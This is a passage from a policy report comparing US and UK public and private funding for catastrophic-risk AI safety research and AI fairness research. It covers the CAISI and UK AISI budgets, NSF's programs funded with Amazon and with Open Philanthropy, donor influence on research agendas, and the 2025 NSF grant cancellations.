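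A small example shows the effect of these choices. In fiscal 2026, CAISI had about $15 million, the rest of NIST's AI work had at least $45 million, and TRAILS had about $4 million, a fifth of its five-year award. Together, these come to $64 million of identifiable civilian spending in the United States. Three ways of classifying this money give very different results.

| What counts | Bias and other present harms | Catastrophic risk |
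|---|---|---|
| Only work mainly about discrimination or loss of control | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Also responsible AI on one side, and misuse and security on the other | $4M (6%) | $15M (23%) |
| Also NIST's general AI research on both sides | $49M (77%) | $60M (94%) |

The figures in the first row are so low because CAISI's official tasks largely leave out loss of control, and none of the five research projects TRAILS funded in summer 2026 focuses mainly on discrimination. The percentages in the last row add up to more than 100 because they include the same $45 million twice. Advocates on either side can cite a row in which their subject looks neglected.

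The British range is also wide. UK AISI receives £66 million a year, more than seven times the combined average of a little under £9 million a year for RAi UK and BRAID. But UK Research and Innovation has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, and responsible and trustworthy AI is one of six priorities for that money. If each priority got an equal share, responsible AI would get about £67 million a year, nearly the same as UK AISI. There is no published evidence that the shares will be equal, and most of the responsible AI work wouldn't concern discrimination.

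So a claim that a government spends ten times as much on one agenda as on the other means little without a list of the programs counted. Judging by the sums that can be identified, both countries now spend more on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities than on programs whose main subject is responsible AI. Both amounts are small compared with the more than $700 million a year that NSF spends on AI, most of which goes to neither.

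### CAISI's actual budget

Two 2026 reports gave different figures for CAISI's budget, and both were correct when published. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million in July. In November, an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), put it at $10 million a year.

The $10 million comes from Congress. The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the text that Federal Budget IQ quotes. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow that instruction. For comparison, NIST put $20 million into two centers run with the nonprofit MITRE, one for AI in manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

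The other $5 million a year came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. GSA (2024) announced the award when the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and NIST's director said it would give agencies tools to deploy AI safely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors a much larger center, says the center had $10 million from the fund for fiscal 2025 and 2026.

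Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, told FedScoop at the time that this "one-time grant" was no substitute for steady appropriations. She and Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked for another $10 million for the institute but did not get it. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, so unless some of the modernization money is left over, CAISI now has only its appropriation. The best figures are therefore $15 million for fiscal 2026 and $10 million as of December 2026.

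This also explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the new £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £60 million planned for 2026/27 is about $80 million, which is eight times a CAISI budget of $10 million. The previous year's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times a CAISI budget of $15 million.

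*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the president's request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million, up from a base of $11.0 million. The Institute for Progress puts the request at $27 million. The extra money would pay for research on American commercial systems, tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analysis of leading Chinese models.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25 for a bill that would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorizes $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, less than the president has requested for the first of those years. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed.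 The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

Transformer also gives a procedural reason for the $20 million limit. A House rule bars new bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which in this case was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match Roll Call's account of Obernolte offering one. The text stayed at $20 million, and an authorization would not itself give the center any money.

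In the summary of its fiscal 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports AI research at NIST and NSF but doesn't name a sum for CAISI. Congress had not settled the year's budget by early December. The stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### How large the center should be

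The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. A limited program, with basic tests and a few staff for international standards, would cost $26 million a year, close to the president's request. Carrying out all the tasks would cost $84 million.

The institute based its estimate on staff costs. It assumed a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It added 10% for overhead, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. At those percentages, only about $7 million of the $84 million would go to contracts and grants. Even with eight times its present budget, CAISI would therefore spend most of its money on its own employees. University researchers would gain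 much less than the total suggests, whichever kind of risk they study.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a center with a larger role, which would include warning the president directly about AI emergencies, testing models for deception and power-seeking, and funding alignment research. The memo estimates that the center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

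Much of the setup cost would go to secure computing. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and a company would take a large risk by giving them to a government facility that foreign spies could break into. The memo therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attack by another state. It cites an estimate that testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one version of Llama.

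These estimates come from organizations that want a larger center, and they differ mainly because they are for different kinds of center. Neither includes testing for discrimination among the center's main jobs. The Institute for Progress also compared its staffing estimates with those of UK AISI, which helps explain why its full version costs roughly what UK AISI does.

More money wouldn't necessarily give CAISI more influence. According to Transformer, it had only a peripheral part in the administration's 2026 decisions to restrict two Anthropic models and delay one from OpenAI, although its staff seem to have tested at least one of the models. No law obliges companies or other agencies to listen to it. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works closely with agencies that act on its findings.

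#### What Britain's share would mean for the United States

The Institute for Progress also writes that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its testing center the same share of government spending as Britain does. That number is hard to reproduce. British government spending in 2025/26 was about £1.35 trillion, and US federal spending in fiscal 2025 was about $7.0 trillion. The calculation then has two steps:

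£66 million ÷ £1.35 trillion = 0.0049%

0.0049% × $7.0 trillion ≈ $340 million

The British total includes local government, while the American one leaves out most state and city spending. Adding that spending would raise the result to somewhat over $500 million. Reaching a figure near $850 million requires limiting the British total to departments' day-to-day budgets, roughly £520 billion, while keeping pensions, health insurance and debt interest in the American total. That would be an unfair comparison, though the institute may have reached its number in some other way.

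By the most direct calculation, the United States spends about 3% of what it would at Britain's rate. That percentage is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model for its ability to plan a cyberattack costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. If CAISI is to do the work that UK AISI does, the better comparison is UK AISI's actual budget of $80 million to $90 million, perhaps with something added for higher American salaries. That budget could pass $130 million after the new British money arrives.

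### Whether one agenda gained when the other lost money

People on both sides tend to assume that funding one kind of research leaves less money for the other. That would be true if officials set aside a fixed sum for AI safety and then divided it. One way to test whether they do is to check whether the money went to one agenda when the other lost support.

The United States provides the clearest case. In 2025 the administration dropped fairness from NIST's agreements with researchers, and NSF ended many grants, a large share of them on diversity-related subjects. Research on catastrophic risk did not visibly gain that year. The administration also removed the term "AI safety" from NIST's agreements, and NSF does not appear to have reopened its program on safe learning-enabled systems. CAISI's fiscal 2026 appropriation had the same $10 million ceiling that Congress set for the AI Safety Institute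 in 2024.

AI Forge, the first big American funding opportunity for alignment researchers after the cuts, came in June 2026. It is led by DARPA, which is funded through the defense bill, so NSF could not simply have passed on the savings from a canceled fairness grant. There is no sign that the canceled grants paid for the new program, though a researcher who lost an NSF grant in 2025 might reasonably resent it.

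An earlier change at NSF looks more like safety funding replacing fairness funding. The fairness program made its last awards in 2022, and the safe systems program opened the next year. But in 2023 NSF and NIST put $20 million into TRAILS, as much as the whole fairness program had offered. The fairness and safe systems programs also each had their own private partner, so their budgets did not all come from a single NSF fund.

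The British government does not seem to have announced replacement funding for bias research after UK AISI gave it up in February 2025. Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge as one source of money for such research, but it already existed, and its £400,000 was less than 1% of UK AISI's annual budget. RAi UK's main award also dates from before the change. The research plans that DSIT published that October list large sums for UK AISI, ARIA and others but no separate sum for work on discrimination. The plans leave out about £3 billion of smaller or unfinished programs, so such a sum could exist.

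Alignment research did gain in Britain, since the Alignment Project began five months after the renaming and nearly doubled in size. The money probably did not come from bias research, because UK AISI had apparently spent little on bias and much of the fund's growth came from outside donors. Britain's October 2026 budget also funded AI security with new money, so ministers did not need to take it from an existing fairness program. HM Treasury announced £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defense programs and the £120 million for UK AISI. None of this was for work on discrimination, but the budget also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, a concern about people's present livelihoods.

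Evidence from two countries and a handful of programs can't rule out competition. Elections changed several things at once, and the Trump administration disliked both fairness research and the institute created under Biden, so its opposition to both could hide competition that would appear under a government that supported them. Still, if the safety budget were fixed, the American cuts of 2025 should have freed some money for research on loss of control, and there is little sign that they did.

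#### Where the money does come from one budget

Competition is more likely inside a single agency. According to Gates and Szakal, Trump's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House proposed slightly less for the laboratories, $725.4 million. NIST said it would protect AI and five other fields within that smaller total, but it can't protect everything. NIST's fiscal 2026 budget of $1.85 billion overstates what the agency had for its own work, because $663 million was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside the agency.

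The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST's leaders could also enlarge CAISI by transferring money from the rest of the agency. It estimates that they have considerable discretion over about 70% of the account that funds the laboratories, and points out that CAISI's work overlaps with AI research at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which produced the agency's 2022 guidance on bias. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, about 8% of the laboratories' funding in fiscal 2026. Some of that could easily come from what remains of the work on fairness. An increase from Congress wouldn't take money from that work, so researchers who care about discrimination have good reason to ask where the money for a bigger CAISI would come from.

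Projects within a single call for proposals inevitably compete. If the Alignment Project had accepted a project on discrimination, that project would have displaced one on alignment. This is probably why the dispute feels so much like a contest to the people in it, who see the calls that exclude them more often than they see how ministers set total funding.

Some of the supposed rivals outside the agencies have asked for funding together. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other organizations urged the House Appropriations Committee to raise funding for NIST and CAISI. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization published the 2023 statement on extinction. Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute, which work on consumers' and citizens' rights, also signed, as did Workday, which faces claims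 that its screening software discriminates.

The signers emphasized testing, interpretability, security and American competitiveness, and didn't mention discrimination. This may have been sensible when Republicans controlled the committee. The request also shows the drawback of agreements like those Stix and Maas recommended, since groups with different priorities found it easiest to ask for more money overall and let NIST decide how to divide it.

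### Whether one agenda takes attention from the other

In 2023, Gebru, Bender and others complained as much about attention as about money. They thought talk of catastrophe would make people care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

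They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterward. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its benefits or about harms it does now, such as discrimination and misinformation. The researchers then asked how concerned participants were about different risks. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, participants who read them should have been less concerned about present harms than those who didn't.

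Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential risk. The sample was large enough that a big drop in concern about present harms would have been hard to miss.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a frightening headline draws readers' attention away from discrimination. They are much weaker evidence about years of coverage, because participants read a few headlines in one sitting. They also cannot show whether editors leave out articles on benefit offices to make room for an interview about extinction, because the researchers chose the headlines and every participant in the present-harms group saw the stories that such an editor might have dropped.

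The results are even weaker evidence about budgets or officials' time. A survey participant can be very worried about both discrimination and loss of control, but a minister with an hour for AI, or a program officer with $10 million, has to decide how much to give each. An experiment that asked people to divide a fixed research budget would test this more directly, particularly if the participants were legislators' staff or civil servants. The public's views also affect budgets only indirectly. Most people in these experiments cared more about present harms, but the governments of both countries moved their AI institutes further toward security in 2025.

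In a December 2023 essay, *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Erich Grunewald examined new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates and funding for organizations that work on current harms. He also considered parallels with environmentalism. He found some reason to think that the rise in concern about extinction in 2023 had not reduced attention to current harms or resources for addressing them.

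Each piece of that evidence is weak, as he acknowledged. ChatGPT raised public interest in all AI topics that year, so talk of extinction could have slowed the growth of attention to present harms without stopping it. The essay also predates the policy changes of 2025. But it covers actual policies, which surveys can't do, and Biden's order of October 2023 is a fair example. Alarm about powerful models helped to produce the order, which also had a section on civil rights. Trump later revoked it, removing its provisions for both agendas.

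Legislators' time is more limited than the public's concern, and the June 2026 meeting of the House Science Committee is a small example of how they use it. Roll Call reported that the committee approved bills on subjects including CAISI, shared computing for researchers, AI education, the origin of digital content and flaws in AI systems. None of the bills Roll Call described was about discrimination, although some of the work they would fund, such as better documentation of models, could help people who look for it.

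One present harm did come up when Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said she had wanted to amend the data center bill to have NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said she didn't offer the amendment because the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members shouldn't assume the committee would consider every amendment. If Rivas's account is right, the majority's objection stopped her proposal, and dropping CAISI from the agenda would not have helped her.

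## The influence of private donors and companies

Amazon helped pay for NSF's research on fair AI, and a philanthropic funder worried about catastrophe helped pay for its research on safe AI. Both had a stake in what the researchers would study, because Amazon sells AI services and the philanthropic funder had already decided which risks it thought mattered most. Critics of these arrangements doubt that outside funders with such a stake should have any say in what public research covers.

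NSF itself chose the winners in both programs. But a funder that can shape the solicitation can affect what research is eligible, so it has less need to influence the reviewers.

### Fairness in AI

NSF and Amazon announced the Program on Fairness in AI in March 2019, and each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Two months earlier, researchers had reported that Amazon's face analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time. Amazon disputed the result, so it had a direct interest in how scientists measured fairness.

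In the first solicitation, NSF (2019) promised that Amazon would not take part in the review, observe it or see any proposals, and would get only summary figures, such as how many proposals fell into each rating category. Amazon paid its share of the funding directly to the winners through its own contracts or gifts, and it could require progress reports, calls and site visits. Its researchers could advise a project with its leaders' agreement. Amazon also got a royalty-free license to any inventions. Teams had to release their code under terms that let any company build it into a product without publishing the product's own code.

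Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, criticized the partnership that May in a Nature article, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. Benkler (2019) called companies' input essential but objected to their power "to frame research" on how their own systems affect society. He wanted governments to fund independent research and make companies share their data with the researchers. The Intercept (2019) later listed the program among the technology industry's ethics efforts, along with a center in Munich that Facebook had funded.

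According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), NSF replied that Amazon had no role in selecting proposals, that the results would be open to everyone, and that many other organizations stood to benefit. This was a good answer to fears that Amazon would favor its friends in the selection or keep the findings to itself, but it didn't address Benkler's complaint about framing.

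The wording of the solicitation gives that complaint some support. NSF wrote that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and help the country profit from them. That goal would have been awkward for a researcher who suspected that some systems should not be in use at all. The lead researcher also had to have expertise in computer science, which suited developing a new algorithm better than studying how a benefits office treats people. However, NSF often justifies research by its economic benefits, and the published documents don't show who drafted which sentence. The solicitation also invited proofs that some fairness criteria contradict one another, which would be unlikely to reassure customers.

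The last solicitation (NSF, 2021) broadened the scope to include social biases and the involvement of affected people in design, and it named face recognition as a field that needed new research on fairness. A sponsor trying to protect its products would probably have left out face recognition. Unlike the 2019 call, the 2021 solicitation let people who worked or consulted for Amazon join a proposal only if their main job was elsewhere and they took part in that role.

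The second round of grants included work on hiring, medicine and criminal justice, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). For the third and last round, NSF (2022) announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects, including work on graduate admissions, risk scores in juvenile justice, and speech recognition that works for more kinds of speakers. One project at Columbia, on fair auctions, pricing and marketing, was close to Amazon's main business, though a study of unfair prices could embarrass a retailer as easily as help it. Amazon's money is hard to trace to particular projects because the budgets in the public list of awards leave out the company's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

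NSF has since archived the program. One of its last grants gave the University of Connecticut $392,994 to study biased health information, according to Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity*. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* reports that in April 2025 NSF canceled a computer scientist's grant for research on how AI could reduce bias in medical information. The article doesn't identify the project, but the description fits the Connecticut grant. If it was the same grant, having a corporate sponsor did not prevent its cancellation.

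### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The second program began with money from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, was also a partner. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant to NSF under potential risks from advanced AI. Moskovitz had also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021.

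NSF issued the solicitation in February 2023, after about a year of negotiation. The agency planned to spend $20 million over two years, so the $5 million grant would cover a quarter. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) says the program built on "the joint goals" of NSF and its two partners, so the donors evidently helped decide its purpose.

NSF asked for systems whose developers could support a claim of safety with rigorous evidence. It also wanted better ways to monitor AI systems in use and, in some cases, to reverse-engineer what a model had learned. It hoped to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes Bengio and Hinton's concern about loss of control in engineering terms. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. Its examples of safety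 did not include fairness, although the list was open-ended and the possible applications included criminal justice.

The donors had more access to the review than Amazon, but less access to the research. They could observe the review process and read the proposals, the unsigned reviews and the panel summaries, although NSF made the decisions. Employees of the two organizations could not join a proposal in any role, even as unpaid collaborators, but NSF would send the organizations the projects' annual and final reports.

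| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funder | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Outside money | Up to $10M of $20M | $5M toward a planned $20M |
| Who issued the call | NSF | NSF |
| Who chose the winners | NSF | NSF |
| What the funder could see during review | Summary figures | Proposals, unsigned reviews and panel summaries |
| Funder's part in the research | Advice, if the researchers agreed | None |
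| Known results | Three rounds of grants; the last had 13 projects and up to $9.5M | 11 first grants worth $10.9M |
| Status | Archived | Archived |

Letting the donors read proposals was probably a mistake. Computer scientists who serve on NSF panels also apply to foundations for grants. A panelist who hoped for one from Open Philanthropy might judge a proposal differently with the foundation watching, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

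The first grants do not appear to reflect the priorities of people worried about catastrophic risk. The 11 projects NSF announced include a monitor for self-driving cars and home robots, stress tests for autonomous vehicle software, and learning systems for power grids. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that two of the grants went to members of the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. Only two of the 11 projects clearly deal with systems that generate text or other content. One is a Harvard project on the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term". The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aims among other things to prevent bias and discrimination.

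The donor gave because of its concern about advanced AI, but most of the money paid for research on how machines handle unfamiliar conditions, and a little paid for work on bias. This suggests that applicants and reviewers have considerable influence even when a donor helps choose the subject. It may also mean that few university computer scientists were ready in 2023 to propose work closer to the donor's main concern.

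A second deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has archived this program too. At least one grant supported by Open Philanthropy is due to run until July 2027, according to GrantEngine, a database of funding records.

#### A small share can direct a large budget

Open Philanthropy's $5 million was half of Amazon's contribution, but it may have had more influence per dollar. If NSF would not have run either program without a partner, Amazon's $10 million brought $10 million of public money to fairness research, while Open Philanthropy's $5 million brought $15 million to safety research, three times as much per private dollar. If NSF would have funded the same subjects anyway, the partners only added their own money.

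Private donors probably had some influence on NSF's priorities but did not set them alone. NSF was already interested in trustworthy AI by 2019, and its call cites a 2018 workshop on fairness organized by a computing research group. It had also funded work on reliable autonomous systems for years, which would explain why so many robotics teams were ready to apply in 2023. Still, a program officer could reasonably prefer a subject that comes with $5 million over an equally good one that doesn't.

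### The House Science Committee's letter

NIST ran into a different problem while setting up the AI Safety Institute. On December 14, 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists the signers. They did not oppose the institute, and two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, later sought more money for it.

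The lawmakers criticized NIST for planning research grants without announcing a competition. They also criticized the research itself, complaining that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims", according to the Politico report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A footnote cited as an example a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, a large policy research organization, which had not gone through academic peer review.

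A spokesperson for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, said NIST had told committee staff on November 2 that it planned to fund two outside groups, without any apparent competition. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or in a briefing for congressional staff on December 11. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

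Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company, said that RAND was one of the two groups. Lucas's spokesperson and NIST would not confirm it. The policy professional's employer had its own interest in how NIST would test AI, which is a reason for some care with this person's claim.

RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and its senior staff had advised extensively on Biden's executive order. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, has ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of them prioritize preventing catastrophes. Critics told Politico that the movement exaggerates the risk of catastrophe, and some suspected it of helping leading AI companies by distracting regulators from present harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who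 co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained on the record of "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

The lawmakers' complaint about procedure was strong regardless of who was going to get the money, because an agency that picks two groups in private can't show that it picked the best ones. A short competition would have taken only a few weeks longer, though NIST could have argued that the executive order set tight deadlines and that few organizations knew how to run such tests.

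Their complaint about quality was fair with regard to peer review, but it was weaker evidence that donors determine results. In January 2024 RAND published a fuller study, in which teams planned a biological attack with or without the help of a language model. The model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were, which is not the result a funder seeking frightening findings would have wanted.

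### Fellows in Congress and the Christiano appointment

Politico had also reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December, it reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress.

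Open Philanthropy's published grants confirm its support for Horizon, but it is much harder to establish what the fellows achieved. A donor that pays an adviser's salary may get a sympathetic listener among the staff drafting a bill, though the payment doesn't prove that the adviser changed the bill. Congress also has few staff with technical training, and an office that turned away every fellow whose sponsor had a stake in legislation might end up relying on lobbyists instead.

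In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute, because they feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. According to the report, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was behind the choice, and one source said the agency had rushed the hiring.

All of that came from at least two unnamed people who VentureBeat said had direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had made the threat. No resignation over the appointment seems to have become public. Raimondo publicly named Christiano head of AI safety in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The same announcement named Rob Reich, a Stanford political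 scientist who has written critically about the power of philanthropists, as a senior adviser.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required. But he also said he understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be uneasy about a program to test for hypothetical risks, and that it would be a shame if the best of them left.

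Christiano's tie to Anthropic was a more concrete conflict of interest than his philosophy. Until April 2024 he was a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and that August the institute signed a testing agreement with the company. His resignation as a trustee ended the formal tie, and an official can also stay out of decisions about a former organization. Recusal cannot address an official's beliefs about which risks matter most. Anyone qualified to run such an office, including a specialist in discrimination, will have such beliefs, so it makes more sense to appoint people who disagree with one another than to look for someone with no views.

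### Companies' influence in 2026

Most of the leading AI companies have helped to write the guidance that applies to them. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta all signed up to help the US AI Safety Institute develop guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. The companies that joined have information about their models that the institute needs, but they also have reason to prefer standards they already meet.

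In 2026 OpenAI called for a larger CAISI. A company might want this because a respected government tester makes its products easier to trust, or because it would rather answer to one federal center than to many state regulators. Neither motive makes the proposal wrong, and a budget increase can benefit both the public and OpenAI. The Institute for Progress also argued for a larger center, using a staffing estimate that anyone can check. OpenAI's influence would be more worrying if it extended to which tests CAISI runs, because a test that the company's models are sure to pass would benefit only the company.

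The clearest case of companies influencing a research agenda is AI Forge, the military-led program for universities. Companies helped choose its research questions before any university could apply. DARPA writes that the companies and officials at its January 2026 workshop reached "consensus on these challenges". Amazon, by contrast, had no formal part in choosing proposals for the fairness program.

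The companies have a clear interest in that list, because DARPA hopes the research will reduce the risk of working on problems that companies might then invest in solving. DARPA also expects to give university teams access to advanced models and computing power, which probably requires the companies' goodwill. But the list doesn't especially favor the companies. For example, a way to trace failures without access to a system's internals would help outsiders investigate a company that refused to cooperate. Nothing in the published agenda suggests that companies kept harder questions off the list, though an agenda can't show what the participants rejected.

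In Britain, companies have influence through both money and access. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. UK AISI also depends on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. This may give them more power over it than their donations do, because a team that criticizes a company too sharply could lose access to its next model. Benkler wanted governments to insist on access to companies' data, but seven years later UK AISI still has to ask companies for access.

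### What the safeguards protect

The best argument for outside money is that it can start work a public agency would otherwise leave alone. NSF opened its safe systems program three months after the release of ChatGPT, early for a government funder, and the donors had begun talking to the agency well before then. Only companies know in detail how their most advanced models fail, so they can offer knowledge that even a rich foundation can't.

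The danger is that funders also decide what counts as a good question. Researchers have studied this most in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies with company sponsors reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. NSF's programs should be less prone to this bias, because their sponsors did not run the research or control publication. The medical comparison is still a warning, since part of the difference may come from the questions sponsors choose, such as whether a new drug beats a weak alternative.

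NSF's safeguards cover the later stages well. NSF chose the winners, required open results and told researchers to acknowledge the outside money in their publications. It also tightened the rules for people with ties to Amazon. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone broke these rules, but there is also apparently no published independent review of how NSF applied them. The plan that NIST staff described to Congress in November 2023 lacked the most basic safeguard, an open competition, and the agency mentioned one only after lawmakers objected.

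None of these safeguards covers the drafting of a solicitation. An agency could publish what each outside partner asked for and invite comments on a draft from people who have no money in the program. It could also fund a second call for proposals on a subject its partners didn't choose. These steps would cost little, and AI Forge could adopt them easily because DARPA plans to revise its list of challenges every six months. Publishing the companies' requests would let outsiders see which questions the companies had asked DARPA to leave out.

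## What happens when the government changes

Outside donors can help start a research program, but elected governments decide whether it continues. NSF's programs with Amazon and Open Philanthropy ended when the agency stopped inviting proposals. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, NSF ended more than a thousand grants that earlier officials had reviewed and approved. CAISI kept its main work through the same change of president. It then lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its results in 2026, under the same president. Britain's institute has served three prime ministers from two parties.

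### Cruz's list

The cancellations began with a list that Senate staff drew up before the election. In October 2024 Ted Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report that accused NSF of letting political ideology into science. They had searched the public descriptions of 32,198 grants whose projects began between January 2021 and April 2024. They flagged 3,483, worth $2.05 billion, as promoting DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives about enduring class struggle", and sorted them into five overlapping categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice.

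The staff calculated that such grants made up 0.29% of those starting in 2021 and 27% of those starting in 2024. They blamed Biden's White House, which had told agencies to consider diversity in all their science planning. In their view, research that starts from ideology produces biased results and damages public trust in science. One of their examples was the $5 million that NSF had awarded to Arizona State University and two other schools for work toward "gendered racial equity in artificial intelligence education".

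ProPublica found that the search used 699 key terms, including "women", "diversify" and "biases". Cruz's staff tried to allow for technical meanings but did not read every grant. A $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved stayed on the list, apparently because plants "diversify" and the project would support a young female scientist. Searching for "biases" is a problem for people who work on AI because statisticians use the word for many kinds of error unrelated to race or sex.

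The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* classifies 100 grants picked at random from the list, based on their abstracts: 40 fit Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. Most of those that did not fit were ordinary science with one added sentence about outreach to women or minorities, such as a project on security flaws in devices that run without batteries. If the sample is representative, about 1,400 grants fit the description, or 4% of all the grants the staff searched. The author shared some of Cruz's distaste for such projects, but pointed out that reading 100 abstracts had taken an hour, a rate at which one person could have checked the whole list in a week.

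House Science Committee Democrats' *Defending Hidden Figures* explains that a 2010 law makes NSF ask every applicant how a project could benefit society, and that many researchers answer with sentences like these about outreach to groups underrepresented in science. Cruz's staff were therefore partly penalizing applicants for answering a question Congress had told NSF to ask.

Cruz released the full database in February 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, he praised the new administration for "taking a sledgehammer" to such programs and asked for close scrutiny of the grants in the database.

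### The terminations

On April 18, 2025, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities. According to AERA's *National Science Foundation Issues Statement on Priorities, Cancels Chunk of Ongoing Grants*, he wrote that both statutes and administration priorities shape how the agency carries out its mission. He also wrote that efforts to bring more people into science should not favor some groups over others, and that research with a narrow impact "limited to subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics" did not serve NSF's priorities.

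The statement still allowed for some research on discrimination. NSF promised to keep supporting work on protected characteristics when that was "intrinsic to the research question" and aligned with agency priorities, according to a passage that NJIT, a university in New Jersey, quoted in a message to its faculty. A study of whether a résumé screener disadvantages women meets the first condition, because sex is part of the research question, but officials decide whether it meets the second.

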